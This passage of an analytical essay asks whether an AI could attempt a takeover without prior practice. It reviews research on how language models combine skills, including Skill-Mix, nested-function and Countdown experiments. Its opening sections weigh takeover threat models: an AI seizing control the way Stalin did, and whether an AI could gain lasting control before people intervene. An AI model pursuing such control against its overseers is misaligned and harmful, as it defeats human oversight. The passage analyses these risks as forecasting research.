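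Neither had measurements to support these estimates, and there is little research to draw on. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. The closest work is exploratory engineering, in which researchers plan in detail how a technology that nobody has built could be developed. Some forecasters instead point to fast growth in nature, such as fruit fly populations that double within days. Epoch AI treats this as proof that physical things can multiply quickly, but as weak evidence about how fast AI could change the physical world.

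Byrnes also asked the commenter why an AI could not gain dictatorial control as Joseph Stalin did, without superhuman intelligence. The commenter answered that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, already held a powerful office as General Secretary, and made and broke alliances. Stalin had never practised becoming a dictator, but he had practised party politics for years, so his rise is a real example of someone using familiar skills to do something he had never done. It is weak evidence of how likely this is to work, because many politicians with similar experience never became dictators. It also fits the commenter's view, which was that takeover would take time, not that it was impossible.

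The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI would need the results of its experiments before it could gain lasting control. If it would, it would have to spend months or years doing visible work while people could still intervene. The slowness of the experiments would not protect people if the AI could gain control first and run them afterwards.

### A competent start, then learning on the way

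A position between the two sides is that combining known skills could make a model competent enough to begin a task, and in-context learning could supply the knowledge it still lacks. In the example of the charity that moves to Lisbon, the agent starts with what it knows about bookkeeping, reads the Portuguese rules, and corrects its second tax return after officials reject the first.

How well a model can combine known skills without practice depends on how much it can learn from a few observations. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that the usual comparisons, such as Patel's figures on self-driving cars, make AI look worse than it is. The humans in them are adults with years of experience, while the networks start from random weights. In Knoche's view, people learn to drive quickly because they already understand roads, objects and other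 people, so the fairer comparison is with a trained model that learns something new within a session.

Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of observations a learner needs. Suppose a learner is looking for the right rule among a million equally likely ones, and each observation rules out half of those that remain. The learner needs about 20 observations. If earlier experience has already narrowed the list to eight, the learner needs only three, using the same learning method.

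Knoche supports his argument with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who gave people a simple platform game and then removed familiar visual cues, for instance by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked the main cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. A reinforcement-learning agent, tested on a smaller related game, was largely unaffected when the researchers removed most of these cues, because it had never used them. How quickly people finish a new game therefore depends heavily on what they already know.

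Trained language models also bring a lot of existing knowledge and skill to a new task. Knoche notes that a leading model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once, or adopt the conventions of an existing program within a session. The objection that a takeover would need practice should be judged by how quickly a trained model learns, because an attempt would happen after training, when how much training it needed would no longer matter. But Knoche's examples are short tasks, and in each the model can read what it needs to know. They are weaker evidence about skills that nobody has written down or that take people months to learn.

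Byrnes commented under the post that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's whole training was unfair, but he thought people would still do better in a fair comparison. He wrote that nobody has a general learning method that could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argued, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. Knoche agreed that some ideas were still missing but attributed part of the difference to hardware. Tesla's car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a leading language model typically runs on machines with more than 1,100. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience.

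Another reader cited Patel's observation that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a trained AI model does. This is a better comparison than the driving figures because both learners start with broad knowledge. But it concerns how developers add a skill through training, not how much a model learns from a programming manual it reads during a session.

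Knoche also describes systems that practise without making real attempts. Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned a simulation of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that simulation. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes a long series of steps, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without playing the real game during training. This is direct evidence that an AI can succeed at a long task without earlier real attempts. However, Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of the same game, and no such recordings exist for a takeover.

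Another system, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of practice. It did worst mostly on games with rare rewards and a lot to explore. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored 100 points, while people scored almost 70,000. A takeover plan is more like those games than the fast arcade games the system did well at, because such a plan is long and gives few clear signs of progress.

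Knoche comes close to the middle position. He thinks broad knowledge, training in managing notes and memories, and a very large working memory could be enough to automate much office work without changing a model's weights. He suspects that methods for updating the weights during use are not far off and would bring faster progress. A less optimistic commenter on his post expected models without such methods to remain slow at learning deep skills.

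The middle position weakens the objection most where a model can learn what it lacks by reading or by making minor mistakes, such as filing a tax return that gets rejected. Some mistakes in a takeover attempt would also be minor, but one that revealed the plan might end the attempt before the agent had learned anything useful from it.

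## Do language models combine skills in ways their training text did not?

The composition argument fails if models only recall their training text. A model that writes a good letter to a Portuguese landlord may have combined its Portuguese with its knowledge of leases, or it may have adapted one of many such letters in its training text. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the usual name for the recall explanation. According to Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks researchers will not agree about the dangers of AI until they agree about how much models understand.

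A combination counts against the no-practice objection if it is new to the model, even if it is not new to the world. *Creative Priming* (2026) takes this distinction from Margaret Boden and adds that the difference shrinks as models are trained on more of what people have written. Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers have looked for sets of tasks so large that no training text could contain most of them.

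### A test with randomly drawn skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists 101 language skills and 100 topics. The skills came mostly from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and how people understand other minds, and include metaphor, self-serving bias, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question) and folk physics (everyday physical knowledge, such as knowing that a dropped pen falls). All the skills appear in Wikipedia, so they were probably in every model's training text. The topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and duelling, are familiar but fairly rare in ordinary text. The researchers published only ten skills and ten topics, to stop developers from training models for the test.

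For each question, a program draws *k* skills and one topic at random. The prompt defines each skill, gives an example of it, and asks for a text on the topic that uses all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. One question asked for self-serving bias, metaphor, folk physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is usually true to a single case) in three sentences about duelling. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a boast by a duellist who called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and said only uneven ground could cause a loss. It used four sentences, one too many, but corrected this when the researchers asked it to check. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question themselves.

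A text earns one point for each skill it uses and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. The table gives the percentage of combinations that earned full marks with GPT-4 as the grader. In the stricter version, the researchers left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
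|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42 | 22 | 9 | 8 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

These models are now outdated, but the test still matters because of the argument Yu and colleagues based on it. Each model wrote three texts per combination, revised each one, and received the best of the three marks, so the scores don't measure first-attempt reliability.

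Some models that did well on public leaderboards did badly on Skill-Mix. Falcon-180B and Tigerbot-70B, for example, ranked above Llama-2-70B on one leaderboard but below it on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspected that developers had trained such models on questions like the leaderboard's. If so, this fits Reed's description of practice that raises a test score without producing a more general ability.

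### How reliable the marks are

GPT-4 graded its own work, so the researchers repeated the test with Llama-2-70B as the grader. Llama-2-70B gave higher marks, especially to models in its own family. It gave its own texts full marks on 90% of pairs, compared with 28% when GPT-4 graded them. But it also put GPT-4 clearly ahead of every other model at five skills, scoring it at 63%, compared with the 36% GPT-4 gave itself. GPT-4's lead was therefore not just a result of grading its own work.

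Human graders were no more consistent. When five language researchers marked five of GPT-4's four-skill texts, their marks on a point worth one mark typically varied by 0.26 around their average, and GPT-4's mark differed from that average by about the same amount. The researchers were stricter than GPT-4 about whether a text made sense, perhaps because squeezing four skills into three sentences tends to produce odd prose. Given this disagreement, the ranking of the models is more reliable than any single percentage.

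### Counting the combinations

With 100 skills, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and 75,287,520 sets of five. Each set of five can be combined with any of 100 topics, which makes about 7.5 billion different questions.

That number alone doesn't show that the training text lacked examples of most of them. Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens and their stand-in for GPT-4's secret training text, holds up to 50 billion sentences. That is enough for every combination to appear several times. The argument therefore depends on how often the skills occur together.

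To estimate this, the researchers had GPT-4 look for skills and topics in thousands of random three-sentence passages. Without the 17 common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of passages that show a particular set of *k* skills on a particular topic is at most

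p_s^k × p_t × L

where *p_s* and *p_t* are the two frequencies and *L* is the number of sentences. For five skills this comes to about 0.07, so the training text would contain an example of at most 7 combinations in 100. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 in 100 in the stricter version. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had an example, about 40% of its successes must have been new. For six skills, the expected number is 0.001 and GPT-4's score was 8%, so nearly all its successes must have been new. For four skills the formula gives 4.7 examples of each combination, and the argument proves nothing.

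The estimate for five skills is sensitive to its assumptions. In the table below, each row after the first changes one assumption and recalculates the expected number of examples per combination. The argument fails whenever this number is higher than GPT-4's score.

| Assumption | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|
| As Yu and colleagues estimated | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| The training text is ten times larger | 0.7 | 0.01 |
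| Passages are as long as the answers could be | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| The skills occur in only half of the text | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| The skills occur in only a third of the text | 5.5 | 0.24 |
| *GPT-4's score, for comparison* | *0.12* | *0.08* |

The result for five skills fails under every change, while the result for six holds under all but the last. The six-skill result would not hold if the training text were ten times larger and the skills appeared in only half of it.

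The most doubtful assumption is that skills occur independently of one another. A newspaper column is more likely than a recipe to contain both a red herring and a loaded question, so skills probably cluster. Yu and colleagues checked independence for pairs of skills but not for larger sets, which would have needed far more computing. If the skills occurred in only a third of the text, pairs would be three times as common as chance predicts, and the check should have detected that. It could have missed weaker clustering, or clustering that appears only in larger sets.

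Clustering also has an effect in the other direction. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes complex combinations as following a power law, in which a few are very common and most are rare. A thousand passages that show the same popular combination cover only one combination. A random draw would then usually pick a combination with few examples or none.

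GPT-4's score is uncertain too. The stricter scores apparently come from only those of the original 100 combinations that included no common skill. On average, that would leave about 39 combinations of five skills, with roughly five successes, and 32 combinations of six, with roughly three. With so few successes, GPT-4's true rate for five skills could easily be below 7%. For six skills, even one success in 32 would be far above the 0.1% that the training text could explain.

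The argument is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 produced some combinations that were not in its training text, but only when it combined six skills. Each additional skill divides the expected number of examples by about 70. A newer model trained on 100 trillion tokens, within the range Patel gives for leading models, would have about 80 times as much training text as RedPajama, so a test of it would need seven skills to be equally convincing.

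### Near matches and shared inventions

Training text can help even without an exact match. If the topic is ignored, the formula gives up to 31 passages for any set of five skills. GPT-4 may often have seen the same five skills together in a passage about football and applied them to beekeeping. For six skills the figure is about 0.45, still well above GPT-4's 8%. The count can therefore show that the combination of skills and topic was new, but not that the set of skills was. Applying a familiar pattern to a new subject is a useful ability, but it is closer to practised work than a reader might infer from the number 7.5 billion.

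New wording is even weaker evidence. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 judgements of passages by people and by models. About 91% of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences did not strike them as creative. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) avoids guessing about training data by using OLMo and Pythia, two model families whose training text is public. Prompting these models to be more original tended to lower the quality of their writing. Larger models and models with further training balanced originality and quality better.

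More recent models can connect things that people rarely put together. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* describes KOMBINE, a test of 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each question asks for a connection between two unrelated things. In the analogy and blending tasks, the model must then use the connection to invent something. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 compared the barnacles on whale skin to the dust mites on a mattress cover. Because a vacuum cleaner removes the mites, it invented a drone that grooms whales. Nearly every model scored higher than the 75 people who took the same test.

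Models were 10 to 16 percentage points worse at blending, or merging two things into one new concept with features that neither had. About one invention in five shared two or more properties with another model's invention for the same question. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to repeat each other as models from different companies. This suggests that similar training leads models to similar ideas, although some questions may have an obvious answer. KOMBINE is good evidence that models can relate distant ideas on request, but it can't show how much of each idea was already in the training text.

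### Why larger models should combine more skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains why a model might learn combinations of skills that were absent from its training text. Arora and Goyal assume that understanding a passage requires several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether the model understood the passage. They also assume that how often it answers incorrectly closely tracks the avoidable part of its error in predicting words. Under the Chinchilla formula that Patel used, increasing both the number of weights and the amount of data tenfold roughly halves that avoidable part.

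Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. Because skills are spread over passages at random, the mistakes can't be concentrated in the passages for most skills, so the model must handle most skills reasonably well. Now suppose a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, misunderstands 5%. If the passages are joined at random into pairs, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a misunderstanding, the same share as before, but each can now count as a test of pairs of skills. The larger model therefore handles most pairs of skills at least as well as the smaller one handled most single skills. Another tenfold increase gives the same result for sets of four.

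There are more than 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000. A model competent at even a tenth of these combinations would have to be competent at many that did not appear in its training text. This conclusion doesn't depend on an estimate of how often particular skills occur together.

The Llama-2 models shared their training data, and the larger ones handled more skills, which loosely fits the theory. But Falcon-180B did worse than the much smaller Xwin-LM-70B, so size alone doesn't determine performance. The theory applies to understanding passages of the same kind as the training text, and Arora and Goyal say that their measure of competence does not capture performance when the kind of text changes. It therefore supports the claim that models can handle new combinations of skills, but not that they can do so in unfamiliar surroundings, as a takeover plan would require.

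### Practice at combining

Small models can also learn to combine skills from examples. For *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues collected 13,957 texts in which GPT-4 had correctly shown one, two or three skills, and trained Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B further on them. The texts with two or three skills drew only on 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, which included logic and physical knowledge, appeared only in single-skill texts. This let the researchers test whether the models would combine skills that the extra training had covered only one at a time.

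Training on examples that combined skills helped the models combine those 48 skills, up to a point. Llama-2-13B's rate of full marks rose from 28% to 78% for pairs and from 4% to 37% for sets of three, while Mistral-7B's rose from 8% to 49% for sets of three. Llama-2-13B reached only 5% on sets of three when trained on single-skill examples alone, so most of its gain came from practice at combining skills, not from better individual skills. The improvement remained when Claude 3 Opus did the marking, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 was just rewarding texts that resembled its own.

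The models also improved on sets of skills larger than any in the extra training, though they started near zero. On sets drawn from all 101 skills, Llama-2-13B rose from 1% to 15% for sets of four and from 0% to 6% for sets of five. Combining skills is evidently difficult in itself. After training, the model earned full marks on 96% of the single skills from the group of 48. If combining them added no difficulty, it would have earned full marks on about 88% of sets of three, but it did so on only 37%.

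These results support the no-practice objection in part, because practice mattered a great deal, but they also weaken it, because the practice didn't have to involve the same combination of skills. An AI that had combined many skills in ordinary jobs might therefore do better at a composite task it had never practised than an AI that had learned each skill separately.

The choice of which skills to combine in training also seems to matter. Wei and colleagues trained small models on examples that joined related skills from different branches of a skill map, and compared this with training on random combinations. A version of Llama-3-8B already trained to follow instructions scored 34.2 on WildBench, a test of complex requests. Training on random combinations lowered its score to 30.8, while training on combinations of related skills raised it to 36.3. A similar version of Qwen-2.5-7B gained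 only 0.3 points from the related combinations, so they may add little to a model that already does well.

### When each step depends on the last

A paragraph that contains five skills is not much like a takeover plan, because most steps in such a plan would depend on the results of earlier steps. An early mistake in a plan can spoil everything after it. For example, an agent that misreads the notice period in a lease will choose the wrong moving date, then hire the van for the wrong day. The skills in a Skill-Mix text do interact, because a limit of *k* − 1 sentences forces at least one sentence to show more than one skill, but no skill depends on the result of another. A weak metaphor loses a point but doesn't spoil a red herring in the same text.

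He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, tested such sequences with Skill²-Bench, which covers 558 skills in nine fields, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps set in a single story. Neighbouring steps come from different fields, and a language model rewrites each question so that it depends on the previous answer. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models multi-step tasks that needed the same skill throughout. The table shows the percentage of correct steps, both averaged over five fields and for planning alone.

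| Model | Same skill throughout | Changing skills | Planning, same skill | Planning, changing skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 | 88.4 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 | 20.2 | 5.3 |

The strongest models lost only about five points when the skills changed, while Qwen3-4B lost almost half its score. This is better evidence for the composition argument than Skill-Mix, because the steps form a sequence and the models are more recent. But performance fell most on planning, and a takeover would require a lot of planning.

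He and colleagues also measured how hard it is to switch from one skill to another. If *A_a* and *A_b* are a model's accuracies on two skills separately, and *A_ab* is its accuracy on a two-step task that uses one and then the other, the difficulty is

(½(A_a + A_b) + 0.1) / (A_ab + 0.1)

A value above 1 means that switching lowers performance. A model that scores 80% and 60% on two tasks separately but only 60% in sequence has a value of about 1.14. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the reference model, the hardest switch was from planning to extracting information. Science questions were fairly easy but among the hardest to switch to or from. A model's scores on separate skills are therefore a poor guide to how well it will combine them, and a list of the skills it has mastered doesn't show that it could carry out a takeover plan.

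The scores also make long tasks look easier than they are, because He and colleagues averaged the marks for individual steps. A ten-step task with one mistake scores 90%, even if the same mistake would ruin a real project. The questions also specify what to do at each step, just as a Skill-Mix prompt lists the skills to show. An agent with a goal of its own would have to work out which steps it needed. This seems to be difficult for models, whose most common failure in Skill²-Bench was to carry on with the previous step's skill when the next step required a different one. A small model's score rose from 34.4% to 68.4% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for naming the right skill as well as for correct answers.

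## What training experiments show about when combination succeeds and fails

Counting possible combinations can't fully rule out that a model saw the ones tested by Skill-Mix and similar tests during training, because researchers can only estimate what a finished model has read. Some researchers therefore invent a task and train a model on it themselves. They choose the basic skills, decide which combinations the model will practise, and keep the others for the test. The tasks often have no practical use, such as rearranging the letters of a nonsense word, but the researchers know whether the answers were in the training data. These experiments can also show what kind of practice a model needs before it can combine its skills.

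### Nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new skills or only brings out skills they already have. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16 so that a model couldn't guess from the name what each one did. The basic skill is working out the result of one function, and the composite task is doing this for nested functions, where the result of one goes into the next.

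Suppose *f* removes repeated neighbouring letters, *g* adds the string's mirror image to its end, and *x* is "balloon". To find g(f(x)), start from the inside:

1. *f* turns "balloon" into "balon".
2. *g* turns "balon" into "balonnolab".

A third function *h* might replace vowels with numbers, so that *a* becomes 1 and *o* becomes 4. Then h(g(f(x))) is "b1l4nn4l1b". The order of the functions matters. f(g(x)) is "balonolab", with a single *n*, because *f* comes last and removes the second one. A model that knows both functions will still get the answer wrong if it applies them in the wrong order.

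Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in two stages. In the first, they showed it the code of a single function and asked for the function's output on a random string. They kept its correct solutions, deleted the code from the questions and trained the model on what remained, so that it had to learn what each function's name stood for. In the second stage, the model never saw the code. It practised on nested pairs of functions from one group, and the researchers tested it on nested functions from another group, which it had seen only one at a time.

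The experiment compared three kinds of second-stage training. Two used reinforcement learning, one on single functions and the other on pairs, and rewarded the model only if the final string was right. The third used next-token training on pairs, in which the model attempted the problems and then trained on its own correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the held-out functions.

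| Second-stage training | One function | Two nested | Three nested | Four nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90 | below 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Next-token training on pairs | – | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64 | 27 | about 15 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning on pairs of functions had never combined the functions in the test, so it must have learned something general about nesting. It could also apply this to deeper nesting than it had practised, though much less reliably. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 73% of problems with three functions and 66% with four. The actual scores were far lower, perhaps partly because some functions lengthen the string and make the next step harder.

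Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the errors. On problems with three functions, more than half the answers from the other versions ignored the nesting, for example by working out one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers did this, and the most common error was a mistake in a single function.

Critics of reinforcement learning argue that it only makes a model quicker to find answers it would have found anyway with enough attempts. To test this, Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose, as the critics would expect. On problems with five nested functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This is good evidence of a new ability, but most of the gain appeared only with many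 attempts, which an AI attempting a takeover would not have.

Llama had also been trained on a great deal of text before the experiment, probably including code with nested functions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes this uncertainty by using a model trained only on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even when allowed many more attempts. Training it on its own correct solutions helped at first and then stopped helping.

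Next-token training can still teach composition in other circumstances. Zhao and colleagues used it to train small models on texts in which GPT-4 had combined up to three language skills, and the models got better at combining four or five. Their examples came from a stronger model, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model learned only from its own successes. The language skills also didn't depend on each other's results.

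### Practising the parts or the whole

Training Yuan and colleagues' model more on single functions hardly improved its performance on pairs of functions. This is a problem for the composition argument, which assumes that a model with the necessary skills can combine them.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues found earlier signs of the problem in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They represented each calculation in tasks such as multiplying whole numbers as a graph of steps that depend on one another, and showed that a language model's performance can fall as the graph becomes more complex.

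*OMEGA*, which Dziri co-wrote two years later, found that reinforcement learning on separate skills did little to help a model combine them. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two kinds of mathematics problem at a time and then tested it on problems that merged them. For example, they trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, then tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The separate skills often improved greatly, with accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rising from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points. Accuracy on most merged problems rose by a few points at best, and on the polynomial problems it didn't rise. The two most successful pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one of the skills with a similar one reduced the gain.

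Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's model failed because nothing in its training rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested this idea. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for the same number of steps, one on single operations on lists and other data structures and the other on sequences of operations. In a typical sequence, the model must start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

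The copy trained on single operations improved at those but much less at sequences, while the copy trained on sequences improved at both. The difference was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and largest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to join later. On those branching tasks, the copy trained on single operations did almost every step correctly, but its accuracy on whole problems soon fell to near zero as they grew. The copy trained on sequences did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply. Similarly, in a small trial with software tools, practice at requests that needed one tool call didn't carry over well to requests that needed several.

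The researchers explain the difference with an upper limit on how often a model fails at a long task:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single steps it practised. *C* measures how poorly that practice covered the long task. Each kind of decision has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to come up in a correct run through the long task divided by its share of the practice examples. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

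Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets 1% of practice steps wrong. If the task has the same mix of decisions as the practice, *C* is 20, and the model fails at most 20 × 1% = 20% of the time. But if switching between skills makes up 10% of the task and only 1% of the practice, the task needs two switches on average. *C* is then at least 2/0.01 = 200, and the limit on failure is at least 200%, which guarantees nothing. In a task with branches, the model also faces moments when several steps are ready at once. Practice on single steps doesn't include these moments, so a model that made no mistakes in practice could still fail the task.

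The model might still do well in either case, since the formula gives only a limit. But the formula shows why a low error rate on each skill can be misleading, and why the amount of practice matters less than whether that practice included the points where skills meet.

Practice at short combinations also helps with longer ones in mathematics and neuroscience. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. After training on chains of two, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on the problems separately. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78% and 58%. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a model that had practised linking two facts by reinforcement learning scored 90.7% on questions that linked three and 88.0% on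 questions that linked five. The paper calls this zero-shot because the model had no training on chains of that length. Accuracy therefore doesn't always fall as steeply with depth as it did for nested functions.

### Longer problems and differently built ones

A composite task can be new because it is longer than the practised ones, or because its parts fit together differently. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that earlier studies, including Yuan and colleagues', often failed to separate these two kinds of novelty. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, one way to make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

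In one experiment, three sizes of Qwen2.5 were trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, then given 32 attempts at each longer puzzle. The smallest model solved 68% of the five-number puzzles and 41% of the six-number puzzles at least once, and the largest solved 75% and 45%. The success rate on first attempts would be lower.

To test new structures without adding length, Park and colleagues removed from the training data every three-number puzzle of the form A/B + C and every four-number puzzle that extended that form. The smallest model still learned to solve these puzzles, starting with the three-number ones. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely used them for the right puzzle. Practice on other structures mainly taught it to tell when this one would work.

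Some structures remained harder than others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each structure, among four-number answers whose last operation was a division.

| Structure | Example | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Three numbers, then one | (A × B − C) / D | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| One number, then three | A / (B − C/D) | 61 | 76 | 80 |

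Because a model writes from left to right, in the last structure it has to commit to dividing A by something before it has written the complicated part. Park and colleagues call this the "lookahead bottleneck". The bottleneck was much less severe in the larger models. With subtraction, the largest model scored 86% on this structure and 84% on its mirror image.

They found a similar tendency in a larger model that writes formal mathematical proofs. In its training data, 35% of the proofs that split into two parts had the harder part second. After reinforcement learning, only 29% of the model's own proofs on the same problems did. This evidence is less direct because the researchers couldn't test the model before reinforcement learning and had to compare its later proofs with the training data instead. If the weakness is general, it would affect plans that require an early commitment whose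 success depends on difficult work later.

An average score can hide such weaknesses. The usual method for generating Countdown puzzles can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A / (B − C/D) in only one, so the easy structure is far more common. Park and colleagues instead chose the structures first and included them in nearly equal numbers. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) found the same problem in a test where networks interpret invented symbols using invented grammar rules. The four categories in which the networks scored above 90% made up 74% of the questions. Their high overall score showed that they could handle new symbols in familiar structures, but not that they could handle rare or absent structures.

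### Written reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments write out their reasoning before they answer, which can turn a composite task into a series of familiar ones. Once a model has written "balon", it only has to apply *g* to a string it can see. Branching tasks are harder to handle this way. The model can work through the branches in any order that respects their dependencies, but to join them it has to find and match results from much earlier in its own text.

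Good examples of written reasoning aren't enough to teach a model to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* trained one copy of a model by next-token prediction on correct solutions that followed a template and spelled out every step. That copy did well on problems of the size it had practised but much worse on larger ones. Reinforcement learning, which left the model to find its own way of reasoning, carried over better to larger problems. In early trials, requiring the model to report its intermediate results lowered its accuracy, possibly because it could no longer reason as freely.

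Long reasoning can go wrong too. *OMEGA* examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a leading model in early 2025. In about 38% of its wrong responses to the easiest problems, the model had reached the correct answer and then replaced it. On harder problems about matrices, it failed partly because it skipped steps that it could do. Its failed attempts contained more guessing, and the share of text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at the hardest, although the calculations it did make became more accurate.

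### When a skill is missing

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice at combining string functions helps with Countdown. A version of their model that had learned the basic Countdown skills in the first stage of training solved 17% of three-number puzzles before this practice and 35% afterwards. Practice with single string functions raised its score only to about 20%. The model never practised Countdown by reinforcement learning, so some of what it learned about combining string functions must have carried over to arithmetic.

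Another version of Llama had the same practice with nested strings but hadn't learned the basic Countdown skills, and it failed completely. Llama would already have been trained on ordinary arithmetic, so it probably lacked something more specific to the puzzle. Someone who described the required skill only as "arithmetic" would have missed this gap.

The data-structure experiments gave a similar result. Training on graphs whose points lie on a line helped only slightly with two-dimensional graphs, which need a different way of measuring distance. Training on the two-dimensional task itself helped much more. But when only the inputs changed, such as when a graph had more connections than usual, the trained model outperformed the untrained one in every case.

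*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows what happens when a model lacks a method. The researchers invented an arithmetic with eleven scrambled symbols, in which numbers wrap round after ten like the hours on a clock. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forwards from the start suits the first kind, and working backwards from the result suits the second. The researchers taught copies of a small model one method or both on short problems, then trained them on longer ones with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of longer problems each copy got right at the first attempt.

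| Methods taught | Finding the result, before | After | Finding the start, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97 | 99 | 11 | 11 |
| Backwards only | 12 | 12 | 39 | 96 |
| Both | 64 | 97 | 27 | 94 |

Guessing one of the eleven symbols would succeed 9% of the time. The copies that knew only one method did little better than this on problems that suited the other method, and reinforcement learning didn't change that. But it made them better at the method they knew, and it taught the copy that knew both methods when to use each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that longer training on difficult problems may produce new methods, so their short experiment with a small model can't show that reinforcement learning never produces them.

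OMEGA included problems that look familiar but need a new approach. In one, listing every case works for short words but is impractical for long ones, where the solver should count all the possibilities and subtract the invalid ones. Accuracy on such problems usually stayed near zero after reinforcement learning. On one type it fell from about 70% to about 40%, apparently because training had reinforced the wrong approach.

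Later models do better on OMEGA as a whole. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 53.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think, a fully open model with 32 billion weights, and 38.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size. These totals combine all the kinds of problem, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from combining skills and how much from finding new approaches.

### Agents that divide up the work

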